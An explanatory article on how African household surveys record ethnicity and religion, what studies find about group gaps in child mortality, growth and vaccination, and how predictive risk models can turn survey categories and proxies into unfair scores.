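# Ethnic and religious differences in health in Africa, and what predictive models learn from them

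## Ethnicity, religion and prediction: what is recorded and how models use it

In many African countries, a child's chances of surviving to age five, receiving the basic vaccines and finishing school vary with the family's ethnic group and religion. Governments and aid agencies know this mostly from household surveys, in which interviewers visit a nationally representative sample of homes. Developers also use the survey files to train predictive models, which estimate something unknown about one person from the records of many others. If those records include each person's group, or a surname, language or village that reveals it, the model can learn to treat group membership as a sign of risk, need or character.

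A health programme with too few outreach workers to visit every new mother might rank mothers by the risk that their children will miss vaccination, using a model that a contractor trained on several thousand survey records. Each record holds the mother's age, schooling, household wealth, region, ethnic group and religion, and whether her child was vaccinated. Two women on the same street with the same schooling may get different scores because one is Fulani and Muslim and the other is Igbo and Catholic. A woman with a high score has little reason to object if it brings a visit from a nurse, but she does have reason to object if an insurer buys the score. In both cases, the score depends on which groups the survey's designers chose to list, a choice the programme's staff probably never examined.

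### Who decides what the categories are

Members of an ethnic group generally believe they share descent, language or custom, and their neighbours generally agree. In a data file, the term refers only to the names that a survey or census office chose to list. *Association between ethnicity and under-5 mortality* (Victora, Barros and colleagues, 2020) describes ethnicity as a mix of culture, diet, language and ancestry. *To count or not to count* (Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, 2022) argues that in Kenya, and in Africa more widely, even shared ancestry is negotiable, and people adjust the names and boundaries of groups to fit what the state recognises and rewards. It adds that most Kenyans still care deeply about their ethnic identity.

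Religion, in the same files, is the affiliation a respondent names when asked, not a measure of belief or practice. The National Population Commission's *2023 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey Woman's Questionnaire* (2023) has a follow-up question for Christians only, which separates Catholics from all other Christians, so Anglicans and Pentecostals share a code. The Ghana Statistical Service's *2022 Ghana Demographic and Health Surveys Man's Questionnaire* (2022) has separate codes for Anglicans, Methodists, Presbyterians and Pentecostals. It also has a code for people with no religion, which the Nigerian questionnaire lacks. Neither questionnaire divides Muslims into smaller groups.

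Lists of ethnic groups vary more. Nigeria has two main series of household surveys: the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States paid for until 2025, and the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS), which UNICEF supports. The table shows which ethnic groups each has offered as answers since 2007.

| Nigerian survey | Whose ethnic group | Categories in the data |
|---|---|---|
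| MICS 2007 | Household head | "Ethnic group 1", "2" and "3", and other |
| DHS 2013 | Each woman interviewed | 11 groups |
| MICS 2016–17 | Household head | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, and other |
| MICS 2021 | Household head | Nine named groups; 29% of households under other |
| Mini-DHS 2025–26 | Each person interviewed | Ten named groups; 26.5% of women under other |

Victora and colleagues point out that the 2016 survey pooled the 11 groups of 2013 into four. Its codes, listed in the online catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) under *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2016-2017* (2018), place Fulani households in the north, Tiv households in the centre and Ijaw households in the Niger Delta under "other ethnic group". IHSN's *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2007* (2011) numbers the groups but does not name them. IHSN's *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2021* (2023)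 gives the Fulani their own code and labels the leftover code "other language", although the variable holds ethnic groups. Compared with the 2021 list, the National Population Commission's *Nigeria Mini Demographic and Health Survey 2025–26* (2026) adds Nupe, Igala and Urhobo and drops Ijaw and Edo. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley cite a count of at least 389 ethnic groups in Nigeria.

Other surveys don't record ethnicity, so analysts use a different variable in its place. Of the 36 countries that Victora and colleagues studied, most of them African, eight had data only on the language spoken at home, including Angola, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Niger. South Africa's survey recorded skin colour as black, coloured or white. The choice of variable can change how people are classified. If a family in Luanda has switched to Portuguese at home, a question about language puts it in a different group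 from its grandparents, which a question about descent would not do. Some of this variation between surveys is deliberate. Instructions in the IHSN catalogue tell survey coordinators to adapt the questions on religion, language and ethnicity to the country, and to delete one or two where a single question is enough to identify disadvantaged groups.

A country can also look more unequal when its survey lists more groups, because a longer list is more likely to include one with very high or very low mortality. The surveys in the 36-country study recorded three groups in South Africa and 32 in Zambia. The study's median ratio of 2.7 between under-5 mortality in the worst-off and best-off groups therefore depends partly on how finely officials had divided the population.

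### Kenya's numbered tribes

In Kenya, the process of drawing up ethnic categories is visible because groups campaign for their own number on the official list. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley trace the lists back to 1948, when British officials counted 47 tribes. The officials took the names from tax and labour registers, which district officers had filled in with varying knowledge of the people they were recording. The 1962 census listed 40 tribes. Officials added two Somali groups in 1969, and the popular belief that Kenya has 42 tribes dates from that list.

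In 1979 Kenya's census office merged the Nandi, Kipsigis, Tugen and several others into a single tribe, the Kalenjin. Daniel arap Moi, a Tugen, had become president the year before, and the merger put him in one of the country's largest groups instead of a small one. In 1999, after newspapers printed leaked ethnic totals, the statistics office published none, for political reasons. In 2009 the list of categories grew from about 40 to more than 110 and included sub-tribes and small minorities for the first time. It also included "Kenyan", an option that an anti-tribalist campaign had asked for. About 610,000 of 38.6 million people chose it that year, and 183,023 chose it in 2019.

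In Kenya, being listed in the census is separate from receiving an "ethnic code" from a president or minister at a ceremony. The Elephant, a Kenyan online magazine, followed several campaigns for these codes. The Makonde, until then stateless, became tribe 043 in February 2017 after a march to the capital. Kenyan Asians became 044 that July, and the Wayyu became 046 in December 2018; nobody announced an 045. The census listed the Makonde under 320. The Waata community chose the name Wayyu because it found the old one insulting, but the 2019 census results list "Aweer / Waata" and "Wayyu" separately. Just before that census, a video circulated in Mandera in which an old man urged people to answer Gurreh (code 509) rather than Garre (code 532). Enumerators had instructions to accept whatever answer people gave.

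The campaigners wanted more than a code number, and a year after recognition 1,875 Makonde had identity cards. But Balaton-Chrimes (2026), in *Kenya's “42 tribes” is a myth*, finds that Kenya has no authoritative list of ethnic groups, that the lists used for the census and for identity cards disagree, and that no law defines what having a code means. Balaton-Chrimes argues that this vagueness lets politicians manipulate groups at election time but also lets minorities gain recognition, as when President Ruto recognised the Pemba in 2023. Digital identity systems threaten to end this vagueness by fixing a contested list in a drop-down menu. A predictive model also needs a closed list, and the people who train it usually use whichever one came with the data.

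### How the surveys work, and the state of them since 2025

DHS teams have worked in more than 90 countries, returning roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. They start from The DHS Program's *DHS Model Questionnaires* and add questions to suit each country. MICS teams use very similar samples and questionnaires, but they ask for the ethnicity of the head of the household, whereas DHS interviewers ask each woman aged 15 to 49 for her own. In MICS data, a woman who has married into another group may therefore be recorded under her husband's ethnicity.

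For child health, the core of both surveys is the birth history. In Nigeria's 2023 questionnaire, the interviewer asks the woman about each pregnancy in order, including whether the baby was alive at birth, when the birth took place, whether the child is still living and, if not, the age at death (in days for the first month, then in months, then in years). Analysts use these answers to calculate death rates, usually for the ten years before the interview. Interviewers record schooling as the highest level the woman attended and the last class she completed. To measure wealth, they record possessions, building materials, water supply, toilet and electricity, but don't ask about income. Statisticians combine these items into one score with principal component analysis, which weights them so that scores vary as much as possible between households. The score describes the home on the day of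 the visit, but a death in the birth history may have happened nine years earlier, in another house.

A sample of this kind represents the country only after analysts weight it. The designers of Nigeria's 2025–26 survey wanted usable results for each of the 36 states and the capital territory, so they sampled the urban and rural parts of each separately, drawing 876 small areas in total and 30 households in every area. Hausa women make up 31% of the 27,188 women in the weighted results but 22% of those actually interviewed. A developer who trains a model on the file without the weights therefore underrepresents Hausa women. The survey files also record the interviewers' religion and ethnicity, according to a World Bank listing of the Nigerian data, so analysts can check whether answers vary with who is asking.

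The future of the DHS is in doubt. Early in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the American company that runs the programme. The contract had been due to last until 2029; according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, its end halted more than two dozen surveys in progress. The DHS Program dates the loss of US support to February 2025. For some months researchers could open files they already had permission to use but could not apply for new ones, and Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, reports that some shared copies without authorisation. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation contributed $39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million.

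That money kept the archive open and free. By May 2026, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), 15 surveys were under way and ICF had released six new datasets in half a year. The new arrangement also produced Nigeria's mini-survey, funded by the Nigerian government, Gates, the vaccine alliance Gavi and an anonymous donor. But the Gates grant ends in 2028, and Abdel Ghany notes that training for national survey staff and research on methods have stopped, and that the programme has no governing body. A United Nations task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027. The programme matters most where other records are scarcest. In the least developed countries, DHS supplied 57% of the under-5 mortality data used for the UN's 2024 population estimates. MICS did not depend on the cancelled contract. Still, if DHS rounds become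 rarer, developers will keep training models on older files, with older lists of groups.

### From a survey file to a risk score

In the vaccination programme's data, each row of the table describes one mother. The model makes its prediction from columns called features, which here are age, schooling, wealth score, region, ethnic group and religion. Another column, the label, records the outcome that the developers want to predict. In this case, the outcome is whether the child is "zero-dose", meaning the child has had no dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The label may differ from the child's true vaccination status, because it relies on the mother's memory when the family has lost its vaccination card.

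Developers typically set aside about a fifth of the rows as test data and train the model on the rest. The training program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, computes a risk for each mother in the training data, compares each risk with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times, until the weights barely change. The developers then run the model on the test data to check whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised the training examples.

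Developers commonly turn ethnic group into a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each category, each with its own weight. The survey designers' choice of categories therefore determines which groups share a weight. With the 2016–17 Nigerian codes, a simple model has a single weight for Fulani, Tiv, Ijaw and every other group outside the three largest. With Kenya's 2019 codes, it has separate weights for Garre and Gurreh. Testing will not reveal these problems or show who is missing, because the test rows come from the same survey and carry the same codes. Victora and colleagues warn that surveys may under-represent nomads and people in conflict areas, and a model can score well on its test data while failing the families that an outreach programme most needs to find.

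Training also sets weights without regard to causes. If children in one group miss their vaccines because the clinic is 40 kilometres away, and the data don't record distance, the model's weight for that group will include the effect of distance.

### How group information can harm a person

A model can get a group's average right and still treat individuals unfairly. Suppose that 30% of children in one group are zero-dose, compared with 10% in the rest of the population. Seven in ten children in the higher-risk group have started their vaccines, but their mothers still get a high risk score because of what other people did or could not do. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An unneeded visit takes half an hour of a mother's time, but a higher premium or a note in her file that she is unreliable does her much more harm. More information about her own circumstances usually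 reduces the error.

More survey data, on the other hand, would not justify a false belief. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group that someone applies to its members whatever their own circumstances, and many stereotypes are not true even on average. Language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce words, can reproduce such beliefs from that text. If the programme's staff ask a model to draft advice for a mother and the draft treats her as distrustful of doctors because of her surname, the error comes from the model's training text, and better vaccination records will not correct it.

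A model can also lead to worse service for a group without using any feature that names the group. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another that is missing or withheld. Officials use proxies knowingly. Mauritius dropped its census question on communal identity in the 1980s but kept one on the language of people's ancestors, which, according to Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, still identifies the population of Indian origin. A model can use proxies without anyone intending it. More than 95% of the Kalenjin women in Kenya's 2014 DHS lived in the Rift Valley. Many other people live there too, so living there does not prove that a woman is Kalenjin, but a woman who lives elsewhere almost certainly is not. If the programme deletes the ethnicity column, keeps the region, and sends fewer nurses where the model predicts that mothers will miss appointments, Kalenjin families may lose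 visits because of where they live. This is proxy discrimination, the worse treatment of a group because a model relies on proxies for membership in it. To detect it, someone has to compare the model's errors across groups, which requires a record of each person's group.

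## What household surveys show about ethnic groups and child health

When a survey records each mother's ethnic group, researchers can compare child death rates between groups. They have found significant gaps in most of the African countries they have examined, but they disagree about how much of a gap would remain if the groups had the same wealth and schooling. If wealth and schooling account for a gap, adding ethnic group to a model that already includes them does little to improve its predictions.

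### Eleven countries in the 1990s

*Inequality of child mortality among ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa* (Brockerhoff and Hewett, 2000) compared child deaths in 11 countries, using DHS interviews from 1990 to 1995. Uganda alone has more than 50 ethnic groups, too many to estimate a reliable death rate for each, so Brockerhoff and Hewett compared one or two fairly large groups in each country with everyone else. Location guided their choice. The Baganda live close to Uganda's largest city, the Ashanti in a part of Ghana that is good for cash crops, and the Serer in a part of Senegal where international medical researchers had worked for decades.

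In all 11 countries, the chosen groups differed significantly from the rest of the population in at least one age band. The study compares the odds of death, meaning deaths divided by survivors. In Kenya between 1989 and 1993, 36.1 of every 1,000 Kikuyu children died before age five, against 125.1 of every 1,000 other children. The odds were therefore about 0.037 for Kikuyu children and 0.143 for the others, a difference of 74%. Kalenjin children, almost all of whom lived in the countryside, were half as likely to die as other non-Kikuyu children. The odds of death were about 35% lower for the Baoulé in Côte d'Ivoire and the Djerma–Songhai in Niger, and about 20% lower for the Ashanti and for Rwanda's Tutsi, who were surveyed in 1992, before the genocide. Only the Bemba in Zambia did clearly worse than the rest of the population, and the difference was small.

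A group's advantage is relative to its own country. Around 1990, 242 of every 1,000 Djerma children in Niger died before age five, compared with 353 of every 1,000 other children there. Yet Djerma children died at almost twice the rate of the children of less favoured Kenyans.

Brockerhoff and Hewett then adjusted the comparison to estimate the gap as if the groups lived in similar circumstances. For this step they counted only deaths before the first birthday, among children born in the previous five years, because the surveys had no information on health care for earlier births. They began with ethnic group alone and then added measures of household prosperity, including electricity, piped water and the husband's occupation. In eight of the nine countries where a group had a marked advantage, adjusting for these economic measures significantly reduced it. Adjusting for a separate set of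 measures, including tetanus vaccination, antenatal visits, recent migration and residence in the largest city, did so only in Niger and Senegal.

Four groups still had a significant advantage when the model included all the variables at once: the M'baka in the Central African Republic, the Kikuyu, the Ovambo in Namibia and the Serer. An earlier working paper, *Ethnicity and child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Brockerhoff and Hewett, 1998), also connects the gaps to political power, but finds that economic privilege explains most of the advantage of powerful groups.

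### Thirty-six countries and the trouble with small groups

Twenty years later, Victora and colleagues compared every surveyed group that had at least 200 births in the ten years before the interviews. Their data cover 2.8 million births in 415 groups across 36 countries, 27 of them African. Death rates differed significantly between groups in 25 of the countries, including 18 in Africa. In those 25 countries, the median ratio of the highest group's death rate to the lowest group's was 3.3, compared with 1.9 in the other 11.

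The researchers judged significance with a likelihood ratio test. They fitted one model that predicts deaths from the child's age alone, and another that also uses ethnic group. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the deaths that actually occurred. Adding groups always raises it a little, because the model can then fit accidents of the sample, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce. The usual statistic is

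*G* = 2 (ln *L*₁ − ln *L*₀),

where *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the likelihoods without and with ethnic group. If 19 groups had identical true death rates, *G* would still average about 18. A country passes the test only if so large a *G* would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance.

The test shows whether groups differ at all, but not by how much. For that, Victora and colleagues used Theil's index, which in its standard form is

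*T* = Σ *pⱼ rⱼ* ln *rⱼ*,

where *pⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the population and *rⱼ* is its death rate divided by the national rate. The index is zero when all the rates are equal, and the study multiplies it by 1,000. Because each group counts according to its size, the index can rank countries quite differently from the ratio of extremes. Take a country with two equal halves, where 80 children per 1,000 die in one half and 120 in the other. The ratio is 1.5 and the index is 20. Now take a country where one group makes up 1% of the population and loses 300 children per 1,000, while everyone else loses 98. The ratio doubles to 3.1, but the index falls to 13, since nearly everybody has the same risk.

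The surveys contain real cases of this kind. The table gives deaths per 1,000 live births. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Country and survey year | Groups | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio | Significant overall | Rank on Theil's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria 2016 | 4 | 67 (58–77) | 144 (134–153) | 2.1 | Yes | Highest third |
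| DR Congo 2013 | 9 | 36 (0–76) | 126 (102–151) | 3.5 | Yes | Lowest third |
| Kenya 2014 | 23 | 18 (0–49) | 95 (84–106) | 5.2 | Yes | Highest third |
| Zambia 2013 | 32 | 27 (6–48) | 220 (111–328) | 8.2 | Yes | Highest third |
| Ethiopia 2016 | 19 | 13 (0–35) | 127 (0–288) | 10.0 | No | Middle third |

Ethiopia has the largest ratio of all 36 countries, a ratio of ten between the Gamo and the Kembata, but its groups do not differ significantly overall. The interval for its highest rate runs from 0 to 288, so we learn almost nothing about that group from the survey. The paper gives an interval of 4.2 to 15.8 for the ratio, which is hard to believe when the two rates are this uncertain. Half of Ethiopia's 19 groups have rates between 67 and 101 deaths per 1,000, a much narrower spread than the tenfold difference between the Gamo and the Kembata.

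Small samples inflate ratios of this kind even when no difference exists. Suppose a country has 19 groups, each with 200 recorded births and a true rate of 80 deaths per 1,000. Chance alone would typically move a group's recorded rate by about 19 in either direction. The highest of the 19 recorded rates would be around 115 and the lowest around 45, a ratio of 2.6 between groups with identical true rates. With three such groups, the expected ratio would be about 1.5. Most groups in the study have far more than 200 births, but the highest and lowest rates tend to come from the smallest groups. In a predictive model that gives every group its own weight, a handful of deaths can likewise produce a strong penalty for a small group.

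Nigeria, by contrast, has a modest ratio of 2.1 but ranks in the highest third on Theil's index, because the ratio is based on tens of thousands of births and the high-mortality group is the country's largest. The ratio might well be larger if Nigeria's ethnic groups were divided into more than four categories.

The largest group did not have the lowest mortality in any of the 36 countries, which is also evidence against the assumption that minorities do worst. It had the highest mortality in Nigeria, where the largest group was the Hausa, and in South Africa, where it was black South Africans.

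### Why the two studies disagree about wealth and schooling

Victora and colleagues adjusted for household wealth, the mother's schooling and urban or rural residence. In their abstract, they report that this "did not affect" the gaps in nearly all countries, the exceptions being Guatemala, India, Laos and Nigeria. In a summary box, however, they report that adjustment reduced the differences in most countries without eliminating them, and in the discussion they conclude that it made no substantial change, with a few exceptions. Even the summary box's version leaves much more of the gap unexplained than Brockerhoff and Hewett's finding that economic conditions cut the advantage in eight of nine countries.

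The choice of groups probably explains much of this difference. Brockerhoff and Hewett chose groups with a favourable location, near a capital or on good farmland. Such groups tend to be richer than the rest of the country, so wealth could explain much of the gap in mortality. Victora and colleagues compared all groups with one another, including many that are about equally poor, and wealth cannot explain a gap between two equally poor groups. Their four exceptions fit this account, because the groups with high mortality in those countries were also markedly poorer than others.

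Sampling error works in the same direction. If a small group has a high recorded rate by chance, adjusting for wealth will not lower it, because wealth did not cause it. The more small groups a study includes, the more of the spread between groups will remain after any adjustment.

The two teams also set different standards for a change. Brockerhoff and Hewett tested whether a group's estimated advantage shrank by more than chance would explain. An advantage can shrink by that much and still be large, as it was for the Kikuyu. Victora and colleagues examined whether the whole spread between groups narrowed. The first team could therefore fairly report a significant reduction and the second little change from very similar numbers.

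The wealth score also describes the home only at the time of the interview, so it suits the five years of births in the 2000 study's adjusted results better than the ten years in the 2020 study. Differences in the children's ages are harder to interpret. Victora and colleagues found wider relative gaps for deaths between ages one and four than for deaths in the first month (median Theil values of 46.9 and 28.9), but the 2000 study left deaths after the first birthday out of its adjusted results. It is unclear whether wealth explains more or less of those later deaths.

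The 2020 study did not adjust for health care, but that cannot be the main reason its results differ from those of the 2000 study, where adjusting for economic measures alone accounted for most of the reduction in the ethnic gap. Testing the other explanations would require running both designs on the same surveys, which neither team did. For now, it seems reasonable to conclude that wealth and schooling explain a large part of the gap where ethnic divisions are also divisions between rich and poor, and little of it elsewhere.

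### Nigeria before and after adjustment

In Nigeria, ethnic differences in child mortality coincide with large differences in mothers' schooling and place of birth. *Ethnic differentials in under-five mortality in Nigeria* (Adedini, Odimegwu and colleagues, 2014) analysed 104,808 births from the 2008 DHS, treating the Hausa, Fulani and Kanuri of the north as one group. In that group, 85.4% of children had mothers with no schooling, compared with 13.4% of Igbo and 18.7% of Yoruba children. The shares born at home were 91.4%, 20.8% and 22.1%, in the same order. Among all children in the sample, 23.0% of those in the northern group had died before age five, compared with 12.4% of Igbo and 9.2% of Yoruba children.

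Their tables allow a rough estimate of how much schooling could explain these gaps. Nationally, 21.5% of children died if the mother had no schooling, 14.7% if she had primary schooling, 10.3% if secondary and 7.2% if higher. If every group had these death rates at each level and differed only in how much schooling its mothers had, 20.3% of the northern group's children would have died, compared with 13.1% of Igbo and 13.5% of Yoruba children. Schooling would then account for about two thirds of the actual gap between the northern group and the Igbo, and half of the gap with the Yoruba. This calculation overstates the effect of schooling, because mothers without schooling are also poorer, more rural and further from clinics, and the national death rates include the effects of those differences.

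Full statistical adjustment gives a similar picture. The next table combines these results with those of Antai (2011), in *Inequalities in Under-5 Mortality in Nigeria*, who studied 6,029 children from the 2003 DHS. The pooled Hausa, Fulani and Kanuri group counts as 1 throughout, so 0.39 means a risk 61% lower. (Antai's figures are ratios of odds, and those of Adedini and colleagues are ratios of the risk of dying at each age.)

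| Group | Antai, unadjusted | Antai, adjusted | Adedini and colleagues, unadjusted | Adedini and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.60 | 0.78 (0.53–1.15) | 0.58 | 1.00 (0.84–1.20) |
| Yoruba | 0.43 | 0.82 (0.54–1.25) | 0.39 | 0.57 (0.47–0.70) |
| Smaller groups | 0.81 | 0.96 (0.75–1.23) | 0.66 | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |

In the 2008 data, the Igbo advantage disappears after adjustment for the parents' schooling, the mother's age at first birth, birth order, birth spacing, place of delivery and polygamy, but the Yoruba keep a large advantage. In the 2003 data, no group differs significantly from the northern group after adjustment, but the intervals are wide enough to include a Yoruba advantage of 40%.

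Antai added factors one step at a time, and the last differences between ethnic groups lost significance only when the model included how many mothers in the community had received prenatal care from a doctor, the final factor. Antai's abstract still reports a significantly lower risk for the Igbo and the smaller groups after adjustment, which matches the earlier steps but not the last. The doctor's care may also reflect other advantages, since a community where many pregnant women see doctors probably has better roads, more money and a hospital within reach. The model includes no measure of household wealth.

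Adedini and colleagues put more weight on custom. They conclude that early motherhood, closely spaced births and polygamy explain much of the gap, and that death rates would fall if people gave these practices up. Their evidence for this is weak. They left household wealth and distance to a clinic out of the adjusted models, so the effect of poverty is counted as an effect of any custom that is more common among the poor. They treat giving birth at home as a custom, but women may do it because they have nowhere else to go. Their data on birth spacing also look wrong. Their table shows 98% of births following within two years of the one before, while in Antai's sample, from five years earlier, the figure was about 19% of all births. They had the place of delivery for only 27,948 of the births, so the adjusted model probably covers a smaller and more recent set of children than the unadjusted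 one.

A newer paper, *The association of maternal education with access to maternal care* (Madichie, Lomas and Siciliani, 2026), separates the Hausa from the Fulani, using a 2021 survey of 10,820 Nigerian mothers. After adjustment for wealth, schooling, religion and other factors, Fulani women were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have lost a young child than women in a mixed reference category, and Igbo women were 1.6 points less likely. Hausa women did not differ from the reference category. Yoruba women were 2.4 points more likely to have lost a young child, which is surprising because Yoruba children had the best survival in both earlier datasets.

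In the same analysis, the association between schooling and child deaths weakened as the model included more features. When the model controlled only for the mother's age, secondary schooling was associated with a 2.1-point lower probability of a child's death. Adding wealth reduced the difference to 1.5 points, and adding ethnicity and religion reduced it to about 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schooling may still have an effect, because schooling, wealth, religion and ethnicity overlap so heavily in Nigeria that a model can attribute the same deaths to any of them, depending on which others it includes.

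These figures may be unreliable. Only 3.1% of the mothers count as having lost a child, but Madichie and colleagues note that 111 of every 1,000 children in the country died before age five in 2023, so the measure must miss most deaths. The share of women with access to maternal care is also 79.5% in the text but 20.5% in the table. The Yoruba result in particular should be confirmed with a full birth history before anyone relies on it.

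### Growth and vaccination

Child deaths are rare enough that death rates for small groups are unstable, whereas height and weight can be measured in every child. *Ethnicity and anthropometric deficits in children* (Tusting, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 DHS surveys from 18 African countries, covering 138,312 children under five. It excluded ethnic groups with fewer than 1,000 children, which left 45 groups. This cutoff avoids unreliable estimates from small samples but leaves out the smaller groups.

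A child's height-for-age z-score is the number of standard deviations the child's height is above or below the median of the World Health Organization's growth reference for that age. Children more than two standard deviations below the median count as stunted. Overall, 33.4% of the children were stunted, ranging from 17.8% of Igbo children to 52.3% of Hausa children. Wasting, which is low weight for height, ranged from 1.1% among the Bamileke of Cameroon to 21.7% among the Hausa.

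The model adjusted for wealth, the schooling of the household head, water, sanitation, vaccination, recent diarrhoea, climate and distance to cities, and it included a separate baseline for each survey. Compared with Fula (Fulani) children, the adjusted odds of stunting were 69% lower for Igbo children and 32% higher for Hausa children. Without adjustment, the published percentages imply odds 54% lower for the Igbo and 132% higher for the Hausa. Adjustment shrank the Hausa disadvantage but enlarged the Igbo advantage. This is probably because the Fula children in the sample come from many countries, including Senegal, where stunting is much rarer than in Nigeria. When the model compares children within the same survey, the Fula of Nigeria look worse off, so the Igbo and Hausa look better by comparison.

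Tusting and colleagues report that ethnicity had the largest association of any factor in their model. Greater household wealth was associated with 31% lower odds of stunting. But this compares the most extreme of 44 groups with the average effect of wealth, and the most extreme of so many groups will nearly always show a large difference. They also did not adjust for what the children ate, so the remaining differences could come from diet, illness, local conditions or inherited patterns of growth. They call the analysis preliminary.

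Vaccination gaps can also be very wide before adjustment. *Inequalities in Childhood Healthcare Access Among Racial and Ethnic Groups of Sub-Saharan Africa* (Azhar, Sárváry and Sárváry, 2026) reviews ten studies, seven of them from Nigeria or Kenya. In Nigeria's 2018 DHS, 56.3% of Igbo children aged 12 to 23 months had all their basic vaccines, compared with 40.8% of Yoruba children and 18.2% of Hausa and Fulani children. From those percentages, the odds of having all basic vaccines were almost six times as high for Igbo children as for Hausa and Fulani children. After adjustment, they were 1.38 times as high. The families' measured circumstances account for most of the gap, but not all of it.

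In Kenya's 2014 DHS, 61.9% of Somali children had all their vaccines, compared with 79.4% of children nationally. After adjustment, their odds of being fully vaccinated were still 59% lower than those of Kikuyu children. Distance to a clinic is one plausible reason, since many Somali families herd livestock across the dry north-east. Distance is a much less plausible reason in Korogocho, a Nairobi slum where Luhya children received their measles vaccine later than Kikuyu children in the same settlement. In a smaller survey of Nairobi slums, the mother's schooling accounted for 78% of the inequality in vaccination.

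Azhar and colleagues conclude that ethnicity affects children's health independently of wealth and location, and that minority children consistently fare worse. Neither claim follows from the ten studies in their review. Their main example of a disadvantaged group, the Hausa, is Nigeria's largest. In the Ghanaian town of Techiman, where the Akan are the majority, a survey of 600 children found that the odds of incomplete vaccination were nearly five times as high for Frafra children as for Akan children, but 91% lower for Kusaasi children, who also belong to a minority. The review also wrongly gives Igbo children the odds of being underweight that Tusting and colleagues reported for the Bamileke, and wrongly reports that ethnic differences in child deaths remained after all of Antai's adjustments.

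### Changing rankings and missing families

A group's relative child mortality can change within decades. Around 1970, Serer children in Senegal were about 20% more likely to die before age two than other Senegalese children, but by about 1990 they were 20% less likely to. In southern Guinea-Bissau, a study in the 2026 review followed birth histories from 1977 to 2007 and found the highest mortality first among the Balanta and later among the Fula. The most striking reversal may be in Niger, where the Djerma had a large survival advantage in Brockerhoff and Hewett's data from the early 1990s. In the 2012 survey that Victora and colleagues used, speakers of Zarma (another spelling of Djerma) had the highest mortality in the country, at 164 per 1,000. Part of this change could come from grouping families by home language instead of ethnic group, but a model trained on the older data would have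 classified these families as low-risk.

An ethnic group's child mortality relative to other groups can also vary by place. Brockerhoff and Hewett cite studies in which Fulani children under two had 10% higher mortality than the Bambara majority in central Mali, but 30% lower mortality than the Wolof and Serer in one region of Senegal. Because a group's relative risk can reverse across a border or within a generation, it cannot be a fixed property of the group.

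The surveys cannot identify what causes the gaps between ethnic groups. They record families at one moment, and interviewers do not ask mothers whether a nurse turned them away. Victora and colleagues raise discrimination in access to services as one possible explanation for the gaps that remain after adjustment. But they also note that groups often live in particular regions, and their model did not adjust for region, so a group may have high mortality because it lives where malaria is common. Adedini and colleagues warn that mothers in some groups may also be less willing than others to report a child who died. This would distort the gaps in the data themselves.

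The figures also lag behind current conditions. A death rate calculated over ten years of births reflects conditions an average of five years before the interview. The newest surveys in the 36-country study date from 2016, so even their rates reflect conditions around 2011, and those from Burkina Faso's 2010 survey reflect conditions around 2005.

The 1990s surveys left out north-eastern Kenya, the countryside around Gao and Timbuktu in Mali (about 10% of the country's population), and Uganda's northernmost district. Later surveys may also under-represent nomads and people in conflict areas. Their children probably die more often than average, so the recorded death rate for a partly nomadic group such as the Fulani or the Somali, which mostly describes its settled members, is probably too low.

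Even an accurate rate for a group is little help in predicting whether a particular child in it will die. Antai divided the variation in children's risk of dying into parts. About 7% was between communities, about 8% was between mothers, and the rest was between individual children. Ethnic group accounted for a fifth of the variation between communities and a ninth of the variation between mothers. That is little more than 2% of the total, even though the country has some of the best-documented ethnic gaps in Africa.

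## What household surveys show about religion, vaccination and child health

Most surveys that record ethnic group also record religion, and researchers have used this information mainly to compare vaccination rates between religions. In about half of the African countries with enough Muslim and Christian families to compare, Muslim children are less likely to have all their basic vaccines, though in a few countries they are more likely. Followers of each religion come from many different peoples and regions, so a gap between the two may have little to do with religion itself.

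### Fifteen countries with Christians and Muslims

In *Religious affiliation and immunization coverage in 15 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Costa, Weber and colleagues (2020) used the latest DHS or MICS data since 2010 from countries where Christians and Muslims each made up at least 10% of the women interviewed. They calculated the share of children aged 12 to 23 months who had received all the basic vaccines: one dose against tuberculosis, three against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, three against polio and one against measles. They counted children with missing records as unvaccinated. They adjusted for household wealth, the mother's schooling and urban or rural residence.

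| Country and survey year | Christian children with all basic vaccines | Muslim children with all basic vaccines | Muslim coverage compared with Christian, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria 2016 | 41.6% | 15.9% | Lower |
| Chad 2014 | 37.6% | 13.6% | Lower |
| Ethiopia 2016 | 48.2% | 26.5% | Lower |
| Côte d'Ivoire 2016 | 56.2% | 40.3% | Lower |
| Benin 2014 | 62.9% | 51.0% | Lower |
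| Cameroon 2014 | 82.5% | 70.9% | No clear difference |
| Uganda 2016 | 59.0% | 48.3% | Lower |
| Guinea-Bissau 2014 | 75.3% | 68.2% | No clear difference |
| Sierra Leone 2013 | 74.1% | 67.4% | Lower |
| Malawi 2015 | 77.2% | 72.5% | No clear difference |
| Burkina Faso 2010 | 85.0% | 81.1% | Lower |
| Ghana 2014 | 78.6% | 80.3% | No clear difference |
| Togo 2013 | 64.0% | 70.2% | Higher |
| Mozambique 2015 | 63.9% | 76.9% | Higher |
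| Liberia 2013 | 53.9% | 70.7% | Higher |

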